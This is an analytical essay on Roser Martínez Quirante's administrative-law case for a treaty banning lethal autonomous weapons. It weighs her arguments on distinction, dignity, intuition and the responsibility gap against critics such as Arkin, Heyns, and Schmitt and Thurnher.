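# Roser Martínez Quirante's legal case for banning autonomous weapons

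## Roser Martínez Quirante, autonomous weapons and the law of war

Roser Martínez Quirante, who teaches administrative law at the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona, argues that states should ban autonomous weapons by treaty. These are weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Campaigners call them killer robots, while in her own texts she mostly calls them LAWS, short for lethal autonomous weapons systems.

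Martínez Quirante's background in administrative law sets her apart from many other advocates of a ban. That field deals with who holds public powers, on what conditions, and who can take them back. She treats killing in the name of the state as one of these powers and asks whether a state may lawfully hand it to a machine.

### From firearms to killer robots

According to a biography in Revista IDEES, a Catalan journal that has published her work, she has been a professor of administrative law since 2002. She has also taught at the university's School of Prevention and Integral Security since it was founded in 2004, including courses on security law and on firearms regulation in the United States and Europe. Her book *Armas: libertad americana o prevención europea* (2002) contrasted American freedom with European prevention. She returns to the comparison in her chapter of *Towards a New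 AI Race* (2019), a book she wrote with Rodríguez-Álvarez. In her account, European states formed by concentrating arms in the hands of public officials, first in standing armies and later in police forces, while the United States began with armed citizens, whom the Second Amendment still protects.

Much of her later thinking already appears there, including the ideas that lethal force should be left to officials whom courts and parliaments can check, and that weapons should be regulated before people own them.

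Her firearms research also explains a fear that, by her account, others have barely examined. She expects armed autonomous drones small enough for a pocket to become the new handgun, and she expects Americans to claim a constitutional right to them. *El lado oscuro de la Inteligencia artificial*, by Martínez Quirante, Rodríguez and Peralta, calls this the "real danger", ahead of the large military systems that diplomats focus on. This is an uncertain guess about American courts. She relies on two Supreme Court rulings, *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008) and *McDonald v. Chicago* (2010), but she also reports that a federal judge allowed Massachusetts to ban AR-15 assault weapons in April 2018. Her case against military weapons does not depend on the guess.

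Martínez Quirante is an advocate of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and a member of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of scholars easily confused with the ICRC, the International Committee of the Red Cross. In the foreword to the 2019 book, Noel Sharkey, who chaired ICRAC when it came out, traces the campaign to a talk he gave in New York in October 2012 to organisations celebrating the anniversary of the ban on anti-personnel landmines. Seven groups, including ICRAC and Human Rights Watch, then agreed to lead the campaign, and they launched it from the British Parliament in April 2013.

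The press often calls her a UN delegate. In *Roser Martínez*, an interview for the Spanish broadcaster RTVE, Requena (2026) introduces her as a delegate at the United Nations for the treaty on conventional weapons. RTP's *Os dados são o novo petróleo da guerra, dos drones, dos algoritmos* (2026), the Portuguese version of the interview, describes her the same way. A reader could easily conclude that she speaks for Spain or the UN.

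She describes her role differently in her own texts. In her 2019 chapter she writes that she and her co-author take part in the UN expert group "for being members of the ICRAC". The Spanish IDEES article gives the same explanation, but the English translation, Revista IDEES's *The dark side of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), garbles the sentence and describes the United Nations as a member of ICRAC. When she spoke at a UN meeting in 2018, it was for ICRAC and other organisations in the campaign. Spain has its own representatives there, and her chapter quotes one of them, the ambassador Julio Herraiz, speaking in November 2017. The press label is therefore loose rather than false, since she is a delegate of civil society who can attend but not vote.

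### Who wrote what

Martínez Quirante and Joaquín Rodríguez Álvarez co-wrote most of the texts that present her reasoning. He is a specialist in risk and technology who has taught at the same university and also belongs to ICRAC. The joint authorship makes it harder to tell what she herself thinks.

Martínez Quirante and Rodríguez Álvarez began with *Inteligencia artificial y armas letales autónomas* (2018) and based their 2019 English book on it. In the English book, he alone signed Chapter III, on technology and society, and she alone signed Chapter IV, on the law. The rest is joint. Chapter IV contains nearly all of the administrative law and, because it is hers alone, is the best evidence of her own position. Its English is rough, and the acronym LAWS sometimes appears without its capitals, so readers may mistake a reference to weapons for one to statutes.

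ICRAC (2018) contains Martínez Quirante's 2018 speech in Spanish and English. In the short speech, she presented an organisation's position, warning that autonomous weapons cannot guarantee compliance with the laws of war, that no machine can recognise a human being as having rights and dignity, and that such weapons would make armed conflict more likely.

The IDEES article followed in May 2020. Its byline lists a third author, Araya Peralta, but the journal prints author notes only for Martínez Quirante and Rodríguez. Long passages on dignity and intuition repeat Martínez Quirante's chapter IV almost word for word, so she probably wrote at least those originally. *Ante el abismo del Armamento Autónomo*, a 2021 book chapter by Martínez Quirante and Rodríguez Álvarez, reuses much of the joint material from 2019. Rodríguez Álvarez and Martínez Quirante also wrote a yearbook article, *Tecnología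 y deshumanización*, which both signed as members of ICRAC.

The RTVE interview of June 2026 is the most recent of these sources. At a security seminar in Toledo, Requena asked Martínez Quirante how far artificial intelligence in defence would go. According to RTP, she answered that she saw no limit, because the technology will keep evolving, and that regulation has to develop. In her view, governments, armies and police can act freely only when rules set limits on what they may do. She does not oppose military technology as such. In the same answer, she called technology something positive and praised two Spanish companies in the sector, Indra and GTD.

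### What counts as an autonomous weapon

In their 2021 chapter, Martínez Quirante and Rodríguez Álvarez complained that states had agreed on no definition of autonomy. They offered a rough one of their own. A lethal autonomous weapon, they wrote, has three basic characteristics:

- It moves independently.
- It selects targets in its surroundings and fires on them, after identifying them and deciding which to attack first.
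- It creates or changes its own objectives, using what it observes and what other systems communicate to it.

A remotely piloted drone such as the American Reaper may hold its course without help, but a crew on the ground studies the video, decides that the figure on the screen is a target, and fires. The crew may be on another continent, but the definition depends only on who performs the *critical functions* of selecting a target and attacking it. The two authors explicitly exclude weapons under remote human control from the debate, but the IDEES article inconsistently lists the Reaper among LAWS.

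The 2021 definition is demanding. In chapter IV, Martínez Quirante reports that manufacturers at 2018 arms fairs in Paris and Abu Dhabi showed weapons able to find and destroy targets on their own. A munition that circles over an area until it finds a target of a programmed type, then dives on it, performs both critical functions. But it does not rewrite its own objectives, so it is not an autonomous weapon under the 2021 list. A sentry gun bolted to a border post would fail the test even sooner, because it does not move.

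The history of the list may explain why two campaigners for a ban defined the weapons it would cover so narrowly. In the 2019 book, they used the same three characteristics to describe "independent" weapons, which they presented as a further stage beyond autonomous ones. By 2021 they had given the same list a different label.

Elsewhere they use a wider definition. The IDEES article defines LAWS as weapons able to select and eliminate targets without significant human control, and the 2018 speech also calls for human control over the critical functions. The wider definition fits her purpose much better, because a treaty built on the narrow list would not cover the weapons that manufacturers were already showing to buyers.

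Much then depends on what "control" means. The usual English term, "meaningful human control", means that a person exercises informed judgment over the critical functions and can stop the attack. Merely switching the weapon on does not count. The 2021 chapter cites a census of 256 systems classed as autonomous and adds that a person has, or can have, control at some point in all of them. Its concern is current research on systems in which nobody would have control at any point.

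Diplomats have since made a little progress on defining lethal autonomous weapons. Morales (2026) reported in September, in *Robots asesinos sin líneas rojas*, that 168 countries had welcomed a preliminary agreement on the definition.

### The laws of war in one village

International humanitarian law, also called the laws of war, governs conduct in armed conflict and binds both sides, whoever started the fighting. Four of its rules matter here, and one invented scene can illustrate them all.

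An autonomous drone circles over a village where an enemy platoon has halted. Its sensors pick up three men with rifles beside a truck full of artillery shells. Two are soldiers, and the third is a farmer guarding his goats. The truck is parked against a house where a family is hiding in the cellar.

*Distinction* is the duty to attack only combatants and military objectives. The two soldiers and the truck are lawful targets, but the farmer is not, although he looks much like the soldiers on camera. If one of the soldiers drops his rifle and raises his hands, nobody may attack him, because Article 41 of Additional Protocol I (1977) to the Geneva Conventions protects people who surrender or can no longer fight. Martínez Quirante cites this article in chapter IV and doubts that a machine could apply it, since whether a target is legitimate often depends on the political context as well as on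 what the sensors detect.

*Proportionality* prohibits attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage. The truck is a lawful target, but blowing it up would probably kill the family. If the shells are on their way to guns that are bombarding a town, a commander might judge the attack lawful. If the platoon has lost its guns and is retreating, the same attack would be hard to defend. There is no formula for weighing military advantage against civilian deaths. Article 57 of the Protocol requires those who plan an attack to make this assessment beforehand and to call off the attack if the assessment turns out to be wrong.

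An *Article 36 review* takes place long before the drone reaches the village. Article 36 of the same Protocol obliges a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether the law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. (The 2021 chapter mistakenly places the article in a protocol to a different convention.) Reviewers would want to know how often the drone mistakes farmers for soldiers, and in what conditions. In the foreword, Sharkey worries that autonomous weapons are by definition less predictable than others, so it is unclear how anyone could guarantee the quality of the review. He allows that such weapons might comply in very narrow circumstances, for example when a drone flies to fixed coordinates in place of a cruise missile.

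Under the *Martens clause*, matters that no treaty covers remain subject to the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. Suppose the drone correctly spares the farmer, leaves the truck alone, and kills the one soldier who is still fighting. No treaty provision explicitly requires a person to have chosen him. Anyone who still thinks the killing was unlawful will probably rely on the Martens clause. Lawyers disagree about how much the clause can justify. Martínez Quirante concedes in chapter IV that jurists must strengthen both the clause and the notion of human dignity before the clause can support a ban.

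### Where states negotiate

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty adopted in 1980 and in force since 1983. Each of its existing protocols covers one kind of weapon or hazard: fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. In their 2021 chapter, Martínez Quirante and Rodríguez Álvarez ask for either another protocol or a separate treaty.

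States have discussed autonomous weapons in the CCW since 2014, first in informal meetings of experts and since 2017 in a formal group of governmental experts. The CCW decides by consensus, so one government can block a text that all the others accept. Sharkey, writing when the CCW had 121 member states, said each had an equal right to "vote or veto". After twelve years of talks, the November 2026 session closed with no treaty and only a commitment to go on discussing options, according to Qué!'s *La ONU se queda sin ley para los robots asesinos* (2026).

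### Her case, and three rivals

Stripped of its detail, the argument that Martínez Quirante puts to these states runs as follows.

1. Nobody can guarantee that an autonomous weapon will respect distinction and proportionality.
2. Even a weapon that did so would lack the human judgment without which a killing is arbitrary, and a state may not delegate the power to kill to a machine.
3. If a state delegates it anyway, a wrongful killing may occur for which no person can properly be held liable.
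4. States should therefore ban these weapons by treaty, under the precautionary principle (the principle that serious possible harm justifies action before anyone has proven the harm), and they should do it before the weapons spread.

Better sensors and software could one day make the claim about compliance false, but they would not affect the claim about human judgment, so her opponents most need to answer the claim about judgment.

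Some lawyers reply that existing law is enough, because it already forbids attacks that break these rules and obliges states to review new weapons. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, whose view Martínez Quirante reports in chapter IV, argues that well-designed machines could obey the law better than soldiers do, because fear and anger would not sway them. Others would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Radiocable's *La ONU urge regular las armas autónomas antes de que puedan decidir* (2026) reports that the UN Secretary-General and the president of the Red Cross committee took this approach in August 2026, when they called for binding prohibitions and restrictions.

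## Whether a machine can lawfully decide to kill

Martínez Quirante argues that a machine cannot lawfully decide to kill, for two reasons that she tends to mix in her texts. Her argument from technology is that machines cannot reliably tell a soldier from a farmer, weigh civilian deaths against military gain, or notice that somebody is surrendering. Her argument from principle is that no machine may make the decision, however good it is. She listed these as separate risks in her 2018 speech for ICRAC, but in her own chapter of the 2019 book she moves from one to the other within a page.

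### What the face-recognition figures measure

The argument from technology relies on error rates in facial recognition, which Rodríguez Álvarez gives in his chapter of the book he wrote with Martínez-Quirante, quoting an article by Noel Sharkey. In 2018 the campaign group Big Brother Watch, using freedom of information requests, reported an average error of 95% in the software British police used to pick out wanted people in crowds. At the Notting Hill Carnival in London, only 2% of the Metropolitan Police's matches were correct. The American Civil Liberties Union then used Amazon's Rekognition software to compare photographs of members of the US Congress with 25,000 police mug shots. The software wrongly matched 28 members with people the police had arrested, and a disproportionate number of the 28 were African-American or Latino. Martínez Quirante and colleagues repeat the British result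 in their IDEES article, but they misname Big Brother Watch and wrongly place the carnival in Camden.

The 95% error rate means that of every hundred people the software picked out as wanted, ninety-five were somebody else. The rate does not count people whom the cameras scanned but the software did not match, so it does not mean that the software misread 95% of all the faces it scanned.

Suppose cameras scan 100,000 people, ten of whom are wanted, and the software raises 100 alerts, five of them correct. Then 95% of the alerts are false, even though the software has wrongly flagged fewer than one innocent person in a thousand. If the same software, with the same error rates, scans 1,000 people, half of whom are wanted, it will find about 250 of the wanted people and probably flag at most one innocent person. Its alerts are more reliable only because wanted people make up a larger share of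 those scanned.

The 95% would shrink on an open battlefield where nearly everyone is a soldier. In a city where a few fighters live among a large population, a weapon that fired on every match would mostly kill bystanders. Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, observes that many of today's wars look more like the city (Heyns, 2017). Martínez Quirante relies heavily on him.

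The ACLU's count is closer to an ordinary error rate, since 28 of the 535 members of Congress is about 5%. But both tests measured how well 2018 software recognized individual faces, so they are very weak evidence of how accurately a weapon built in 2026 would distinguish soldiers from civilians. They better support the warning in her speech that states should not give "a blank check to future technology", because police forces were already using this software when campaigners published the results.

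### Reading a battlefield

Recognising a face is different from applying the law. Heyns points out that when a weapon searches for a particular face, a programmer has already chosen the target, so the machine has not drawn any distinction itself. Under the laws of war, whether a person is a lawful target depends on their status and conduct, which cannot be determined from their face.

Proportionality looks even harder for a machine to apply. The value of a target changes from moment to moment in a conflict, and lawyers explain the rule with ideas such as good faith, common sense and what a reasonable commander would do. Heyns found it difficult to imagine anyone translating these ideas into a program.

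In her 2019 chapter, Martínez Quirante also cites a warning from the political scientist Michael Horowitz. A system trained for one task may fail when its surroundings change, and two hostile systems may together create a situation that neither can handle. Horowitz was describing systems that only play chess or interpret images. The general-purpose models of 2026 are much less narrow, so this part of her evidence is dated, but the concern about hostile systems meeting each other still applies.

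Scholars disagree about how long the argument from technology will last. *Beyond the Ban* divides them into "techno-pessimists", who insist that autonomous weapons will never be able to comply with the laws of war, and "techno-optimists", who expect them to comply and to make war less violent. Martínez Quirante is a mild pessimist by this standard, since she says in her speech only that such weapons cannot guarantee compliance.

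Heyns, the scholar who matters most to Martínez Quirante's dignity argument, belongs in neither camp. In his 2013 report as special rapporteur, *Informe del Relator Especial sobre las ejecuciones extrajudiciales, sumarias o arbitrarias*, he thought that a weapon might comply with the law if it only returned fire and fought on a traditional battlefield, but might fail if it had to distinguish a civilian holding a large piece of metal from a fighter out of uniform. By 2017 he expected the number of lawful cases to grow, which would weaken the argument from technology. He added that autonomous weapons might meet the duty to take precautions more easily than the requirements of distinction or proportionality, because they can wait above a target and calculate the angle of attack least likely to hurt civilians.

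### From arbitrary killing to human dignity

The argument from principle does not depend on any of this. Put in order, it has four steps:

1. A killing is lawful only if it is not arbitrary.
2. To avoid being arbitrary, it needs an informed decision and a human judgment, since only a human being can fully recognise the value of the life at stake.
3. A machine cannot supply that judgment, because it processes a person as data. In the speech she says that it sees "a bit of information".
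4. A killing by a machine is therefore arbitrary and violates the victim's dignity, even if the machine never picks the wrong person.

The opening step is orthodox. Human rights law forbids the arbitrary taking of life, and it continues to apply in wartime. (Martínez Quirante, following the philosopher Patrick Lin, goes further and includes a right not to die as "collateral damage". Existing law does not go that far, because proportionality tolerates some incidental civilian deaths.)

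The argument has a problem at its second step. As Heyns explains, the laws of war determine whether a killing during hostilities is arbitrary. If a drone kills an enemy soldier in an attack that respects distinction, proportionality and precaution, the killing is not arbitrary on the usual reading, whether a person or a machine selected him. Martínez Quirante therefore needs a further rule that a human must select the target.

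Heyns, following the philosopher Peter Asaro, thinks that such a rule is implicit in the laws of war. In the English text of his report to the United Nations, he also cites a Hague Convention of 1907 that requires a person to command combatants. This is weak support, because a rule about who commands combatants does not settle who or what must choose each target. He also cites the Martens clause, which demands humanity in matters that treaties leave open. Martínez Quirante relies on the clause too, but she admits that jurists must strengthen it first.

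She also appeals to *ius cogens*, the peremptory norms of international law, which states may not set aside even by agreement. She asserts, without arguing for it, that these norms include the fundamental rules of humanitarian law and that autonomous weapons violate them. Even if the duty to spare civilians is peremptory, it does not follow that a duty to have a human choose each enemy soldier to attack is too. A norm normally becomes peremptory only when states as a whole accept it, and by her own account France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States had refused even to negotiate a treaty on fully autonomous weapons.

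Heyns's best argument for the second step is an analogy with the death penalty. Human rights bodies widely condemn laws that make a death sentence mandatory for everyone who meets certain criteria. Even where execution is legal, a judge must consider the particular case. Whoever programs or activates an autonomous weapon decides in advance and in the abstract that people who meet certain criteria will die, and nobody considers the particular person the weapon targets.

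The analogy is good but not perfect, because a court has its prisoner in custody and has time to deliberate, while a commander may lawfully order an attack on a whole category of people, such as the members of an enemy unit. Heyns accepts that commanders may do this, but he insists that a human must have considered, at some point in the process leading to an attack, whether that particular use of force is necessary.

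On dignity, Martínez Quirante uses Heyns's reading of Kant, which holds that people have a right to be treated as unique and complete human beings, above all when their lives are at stake. If the killer were a machine, the victim could not appeal to its humanity. Heyns concedes that victims of modern war rarely get this chance. An artillery crew many kilometres away cannot hear anybody plead. But he argues that some slight hope of mercy has always remained, and that autonomous weapons would end it.

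Amanda Sharkey (2018), not to be confused with Noel Sharkey of ICRAC, names Birnbacher, Pop and Saxton among the critics who object to basing the case on dignity. Treaties also protect dignity unevenly. Heyns notes that the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights expressly protects it, while the European Convention on Human Rights does not recognise it as a right.

### Intuition

Martínez Quirante's most distinctive addition is her argument that the law tacitly assumes human intuition whenever it gives an official discretion, because lawmakers expected officials to be human. She collects definitions from psychologists and management scholars and finds they largely agree that intuition is fast and unconscious, draws on experience and emotion, and leaves room for creativity. She says machines can imitate intuition but cannot feel it.

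Martínez Quirante's own sources make her point about intuition less secure than she suggests. She reports the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's warning that people should not always trust their intuition, and Gary Klein's view that it is a skill people can learn. If intuition comes largely from experience, a machine trained on many examples may acquire something that works in much the same way. The machine would still be unable to feel, so she would have to explain why the law requires feeling.

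Intuition also fits poorly with Heyns's position. He wants someone to take time and deliberate before using force, whereas intuition works quickly and without conscious reasoning. Perhaps good commanders need both deliberation and intuition. But a soldier who shoots a stranger because something felt wrong has used his intuition, and defenders of autonomous weapons hope to prevent this kind of killing.

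### The German judgment on hijacked aircraft

Martínez Quirante's main precedent is the *Judgment of 15 February 2006* by Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht). The court struck down as unconstitutional a provision of the Aviation Security Act that had allowed the armed forces to shoot down a hijacked airliner if the hijackers meant to use it to kill people on the ground. Martínez Quirante, again following Lin, explains that the law treated the people on board as objects, and that autonomous weapons would do the same by reducing people to numbers.

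She is right about the passengers and crew. The court held that a state which killed them to save others would treat them as "mere objects", even if they would probably have died anyway and even though the state also had a duty to protect the people on the ground. The judges called it an "entirely preposterous fiction" that people who board a plane consent to being shot down, and they rejected the argument that the passengers had become part of the weapon. The ruling supports her against anyone who thinks that saving more lives is always enough to justify a killing.

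But she leaves out what the court decided about the hijackers. If only attackers were on board, shooting down the plane would not violate their dignity. The judges reasoned that holding people responsible for what they have freely chosen to do treats them as conscious subjects. The attackers could also save themselves at any moment by turning away or landing. (The provision still failed as a whole, because the German constitution did not let the armed forces use military weapons in such an emergency.)

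A combatant resembles the hijacker more than the passenger, because he takes part in the violence and can usually surrender. The likeness is imperfect. A conscript may have had no choice, and the enemy may lawfully attack a soldier asleep in his barracks, even though he threatens nobody at that moment. The court also limited its ruling to deployments "outside of a state of war", so its reasoning does not directly protect combatants against a machine.

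Civilians near a military target seem more like the passengers. Yet if the court's reasoning applied to them in wartime, it would also cast doubt on the legality of many attacks by human pilots, because proportionality permits some attacks that will foreseeably kill innocent people. The precedent would support restrictions far broader than Martínez Quirante wants.

A more basic difficulty is that no machine was involved. The defence minister or a deputy would have considered the case and given the order to shoot. The killing would still have violated the passengers' dignity because of what the state did to them, regardless of who made the decision.

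She could draw a better argument from the passage on the hijackers, who keep their dignity partly because the state responds to what they do. A warning shot gives them a chance to show that they are harmless. A weapon that could not recognise surrender would deny a soldier the same chance, and so would fail to treat him as someone who can change his mind. This argument would cover combatants as well as bystanders. But like the argument from technology, it would depend on the weapon's limitations, and would not apply to a weapon that could recognise surrender.

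### The case for the machines

Ronald Arkin's argument, which Martínez-Quirante and Rodríguez-Álvarez report fairly, starts from how badly people behave in war. He claims that a robot can carry better sensors than a soldier and accept risks that nobody would ask a soldier to take. He also claims that it will not act immorally out of fear or anger, and will not share a soldier's cognitive biases. Arkin concludes that well-designed robots could avoid civilian casualties better than human fighters do.

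Heyns gives the example of a soldier who cannot tell whether a stranger is a fighter and might shoot at once, out of an instinct to survive. A robot has no such instinct, so it could move closer and fire only if the stranger fires first, which fits the legal presumption that a person of doubtful status is a civilian. Robots also would not take revenge or rape, and they could leave a digital record of everything they did. Arkin has proposed building an "ethical governor" into military robots to keep them within the laws of war.

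If such machines did comply better than people, Heyns adds, commanders might even have a duty to use them. Some human rights groups already argue that armies that have precision bombs should use them instead of indiscriminate ones. Banning machines that complied better than people would lead to more civilian deaths.

Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) argue in *Out of the Loop* that the laws of war balance military necessity against humanity and have never required a fair fight. Both taught at the US Naval War College but wrote in their own names. They say some autonomous weapons would be unlawful in themselves under existing customary law, while others would be unlawful only if used in a way that broke the rules on attacks. An example, not theirs, is a weapon that is unfit for a crowded city but might be lawful against warships on the open sea.

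They also do not accept that full autonomy removes human beings altogether, because someone has to program the weapon and someone has to decide to use it in a particular place. Martínez Quirante answers this directly in her speech, saying that a program's results are not human decisions just because people wrote the program.

Schmitt and Thurnher also give military reasons. An enemy can jam the link between a drone and its operator, and future combat may move too fast for people to follow. They call an outright ban "insupportable", and also premature because no such weapons had gone beyond the design stage. That last reason no longer applies, since manufacturers were displaying the weapons at arms fairs by 2018, according to Martínez Quirante. The main legal point has held up better because it does not depend on how many of the weapons exist.

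### The soldiers who held their fire

Martínez Quirante replies that even if autonomous weapons produced better results on a cost-benefit calculation, states should still ban them for legal and ethical reasons. This is a complete answer if the argument from principle is sound. Heyns argues much the same in his UN report, saying that if it is inherently wrong to let machines decide whom to kill, no level of technical competence can justify it.

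Martínez Quirante also argues that human emotion saves lives. Many men and women, she writes, have refused to press a button that would have escalated a conflict, though she names none of them. In the trenches of the First World War, opposing soldiers arranged unofficial truces through non-verbal signals. She adds that studies of soldiers' experiences support the idea that people are naturally reluctant to kill. Heyns gives a named example, the German pilot Franz Stigler, who came upon a damaged Allied B-17 bomber in December 1943 and escorted it to safety instead of shooting it down.

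These are good examples, but they concern Arkin's question of how many people live and die, which is a different one. Removing emotion would remove both Stigler's mercy and the panic that leads a soldier to shoot a civilian. Which matters more is an empirical question that a handful of cases on either side will not settle.

Designers could also make a robot hold its fire more often than the law requires. Heyns doubts that the arms market would reward such restraint. He also suspects that wars would be easier to start if one side suffered no casualties, so total deaths might rise even if each war killed fewer people. This second point is probably a stronger reply to Arkin than the argument from the trench truces.

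The examples do not show that killing by machine is unlawful either. The law would have allowed Stigler to shoot. His mercy was admirable because it went beyond his legal duty, so a machine does not break the law merely by lacking mercy.

### If machines acquired human values

Martínez Quirante's 2019 chapter leaves it unclear how firmly she holds the argument from principle. She writes that the ethical foundations of the human mind, such as the sense of responsibility, "could and should be a future part of the algorithms" behind artificial intelligence. A few pages later she says that states should not transfer lethal powers to autonomous systems if their algorithms cannot achieve the necessary human characteristics. She never says that a machine with those characteristics would be acceptable, but her condition leaves that possibility open, and a ban based purely on principle would not need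 it.

Elsewhere in the chapter, Martínez Quirante argues that states should ban these weapons even if they come to behave like human beings, and that programming them to comply with the laws of war would not be enough even if it were possible. In the IDEES article, she and her colleagues take a firmer position, calling it a myth that correct coding could make machines behave ethically. At most, they say, a machine could simulate the ethics of its programmer.

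Perhaps the human characteristics she has in mind include real feeling, which she thinks machines can never have. That would reconcile these passages and make the ban permanent, but the ban would then rest on a contested claim about machine minds. Heyns offers her a way to avoid that claim. He imagines a computer whose rulings lawyers could not tell from those of a human judge, and he argues that people would still regard justice as something human beings should dispense. On this view, the decision belongs to humans, whatever the machine can do or feel.

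That version of the argument holds however much the technology improves. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons Put Human Dignity First* recommends a similar choice to campaigners, because an objection based on distinction is more open to "technological fixes". But if a state owned an autonomous weapon that would kill fewer civilians than its soldiers would, Martínez Quirante would have to tell the state not to use it, and some civilians would die as a result. The German court accepted a loss of this kind to protect innocent passengers, whereas she would be accepting it largely for the sake of enemy fighters, whom a human soldier could lawfully kill anyway.

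## Human control and responsibility for unlawful killings

Martínez Quirante fears that when an autonomous weapon kills someone unlawfully, no court will be able to convict anyone. Lawyers call this a responsibility gap. In the village described earlier, a soldier who deliberately shot the farmer after he had put down his rifle and raised his hands would be a war criminal, but if the drone shot him, there might be nobody to convict.

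### Who might answer for the farmer

In her chapter of her 2019 book with Rodríguez-Álvarez, Martínez Quirante lists the people a prosecutor might consider, including the politicians and officers who funded the weapon and sent it into action, the programmer, the manufacturer, and the person who activated it. Each could say that the machine made the decision. She relies on *Mind the Gap* (2015), a report by Human Rights Watch and a clinic at Harvard Law School, for the legal detail.

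The person who switched the drone on did not choose the farmer as its target. Human Rights Watch concludes that he would be directly guilty only in the rare cases where a prosecutor could prove that he meant to commit a crime by misusing the weapon.

His commander has a wider duty. A superior is guilty if he knew or should have known that a subordinate was committing a crime, and failed to prevent or punish it. But a drone cannot form a criminal intention, so it cannot commit a crime for which the commander would be responsible. Even if courts ignored that difficulty, the commander might have had no reason to expect this killing, or no way to stop it because the radio link had failed or the drone acted too fast.

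The programmer wrote the code long before the farmer's death and probably neither intended nor foresaw it. The same is true of the manufacturer, so the family might sue for compensation instead. They would probably lose in the United States, where a contractor is immune if it built the weapon to the government's specifications and did not deliberately mislead the military. The family would also have to prove that the drone was defective, and the farmer's death alone would not prove this, because lawful attacks also kill civilians.

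The US military is immune from lawsuits over its policy decisions, which would probably include officials' decision to buy the drone. It is also immune from lawsuits over combat and acts committed abroad. These immunities come from US law, and a family suing in another country might do better. Human Rights Watch uses the United States as its example because the country is generally friendly to litigation.

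A no-fault scheme could pay a victim's family without requiring them to prove a defect. Human Rights Watch does not accept this as a substitute for accountability, because the scheme would not punish anyone or deter future killings.

The remaining candidate for responsibility is the drone itself. Martínez Quirante notes that the legal scholar Ying Hu suggests criminal liability for robots could help investigators identify the guilty people behind them. She sides with the Spanish jurist Quintero Olivares, who firmly rejects the idea. Convicting a drone would be only for show, since the machine would neither understand nor fear the punishment.

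### What existing law already covers

Many military powers think existing law is enough. Telos' *Hacia un marco ético para las guerras algorítmicas* (2025) lists the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and South Korea among them. Their case is stronger than the account above suggests, because both Additional Protocol I and customary law make a state responsible for what its armed forces do in war. That includes sending a drone into a village, and the state may owe compensation for the result.

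The commander also has his own duties. If he knows that the drone cannot recognise surrender but sends it where people are likely to surrender, a prosecutor can charge him for that decision without showing that the drone intended anything. Schmitt and Thurnher similarly say that somebody always decides to use the weapon. Julio Herraiz, the Spanish ambassador whom Martínez Quirante quotes, wanted designers to include technical features that would help investigators attribute responsibility. He said that responsibility should fall on the operator and on anyone who orders an unlawful use.

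But this does not cover a careful commander who tested the drone and had good reason to trust it. If the drone kills the farmer anyway, the state may pay compensation, but probably nobody is guilty of a crime.

Martínez Quirante writes that under international humanitarian law someone has to be "directly responsible" when civilians die. This is not true in general, because the proportionality rule permits some civilian deaths, and a soldier who kills a civilian through an honest and reasonable mistake does not normally commit a war crime. Human Rights Watch, her main source, makes the narrower claim that the law requires personal accountability for grave breaches, meaning war crimes, and it accepts that a robot could kill civilians lawfully.

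Part of her complaint is still sound. A soldier who shoots a man whose hands are up usually means to do it. An autonomous weapon could do the same without intent, and every drone running the same software might repeat the error. Such killings would resemble the crash of a faulty missile if they were rare, but if states left most of the killing in a war to machines, much of it could fall outside criminal law. The strength of the argument depends heavily on how often such killings would happen, which nobody knows.

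### Prosecuting the developers

Martínez Quirante wants criminal law to apply before an autonomous weapon kills anyone. She argues that people who create or transfer a fully autonomous lethal system, and who know or should know what it is, must not be able to plead that they were following orders. She cites the Nuremberg tribunal, which held in 1946 that crimes "are committed by men, not by abstract entities".

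She also wants states to create new crimes, including conspiracy to commit genocide or selective assassination through independent "synthetic beings". Her model is American antitrust law, which punishes companies for conspiring to fix prices or divide a market. She writes that any democracy that failed to pass such laws would be flagrantly violating its own constitution.

These proposals are not ready to become law. Removing the defence of superior orders has no effect unless the act ordered is a crime, and developing an autonomous weapon is generally not a crime today. Genocide requires an intention to destroy a group, which an engineer working on a border drone would almost never have. Martínez Quirante also limits the new offences to weapons with "non-defensive purposes", but almost any arms programme could claim to be defensive. In their 2021 chapter, she and Rodríguez Álvarez themselves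 describe national defence as a possible subterfuge for developing these weapons.

The remedy also weakens the responsibility gap as an argument for a ban, because parliaments that can make it a crime to build the weapon can also make it a crime to deploy it recklessly. Human Rights Watch objects that liability without fault would not provide deterrence or retribution, but that objection does not apply to recklessness, which is a form of fault. Such a law would not punish a commander who deployed the weapon carefully, but it is hard to see why he should be punished unless deploying it was wrong in the first place. Martínez Quirante's own field is the best place to look for a reason to think it was.

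### Killing as a discretionary power

A public power is discretionary when its holder can choose among several lawful courses of action. Discretion ranges from none, as when an official applies a fixed fee, to a great deal, as when a minister decides where to build a road. Martínez Quirante places lethal force at the most discretionary end of this range, most clearly in a chapter she wrote alone for *Digitalización de la guerra, lo humano, el arte y los espacios urbanos* (2021), edited by González López, Hernández Mar and Rozga Luter. There she follows Guaita, a specialist in military law, who wrote in 1960 that armies have far wider discretion than civil authorities. She argues that powers this broad require a human hierarchy in which people answer to their superiors.

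In her view, the law gives such powers only to bodies with human capacities. She accepts software in routine administration, and cites the algorithm that adjusts traffic lights in Los Angeles. She quotes the American law professors Coglianese and Lehr, who defend public agencies' use of machine learning as long as officials can reject its results or "pull the plug". But she holds that discretionary decisions that need intuition must stay with people.

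A delegation must also be revocable. Under Article 9 of Spain's Law 40/2015, a body that has delegated a power can take it back at any time. This may be impossible with an autonomous weapon. If a government signs a ceasefire while its drone is out of radio contact, the drone may go on attacking.

Courts must also be able to review how the power is used. Martínez Quirante quotes a 1992 ruling by the Spanish Supreme Court that discretion must not be capricious and must rest on proven facts. She concedes that judges cannot review the political part of any discretionary decision. But she thinks they could not audit a machine's decision at all, because nobody may be able to reconstruct how the software reached it.

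Revocability is the more convincing of these two conditions. Courts seldom review a human soldier's choice of target either. The American rulings she cites to show that courts can control military power abroad concerned prisoners. After the farmer's death, investigators might learn more from the drone's records than from a frightened soldier's memory, and a court could still examine the human decision to send the drone.

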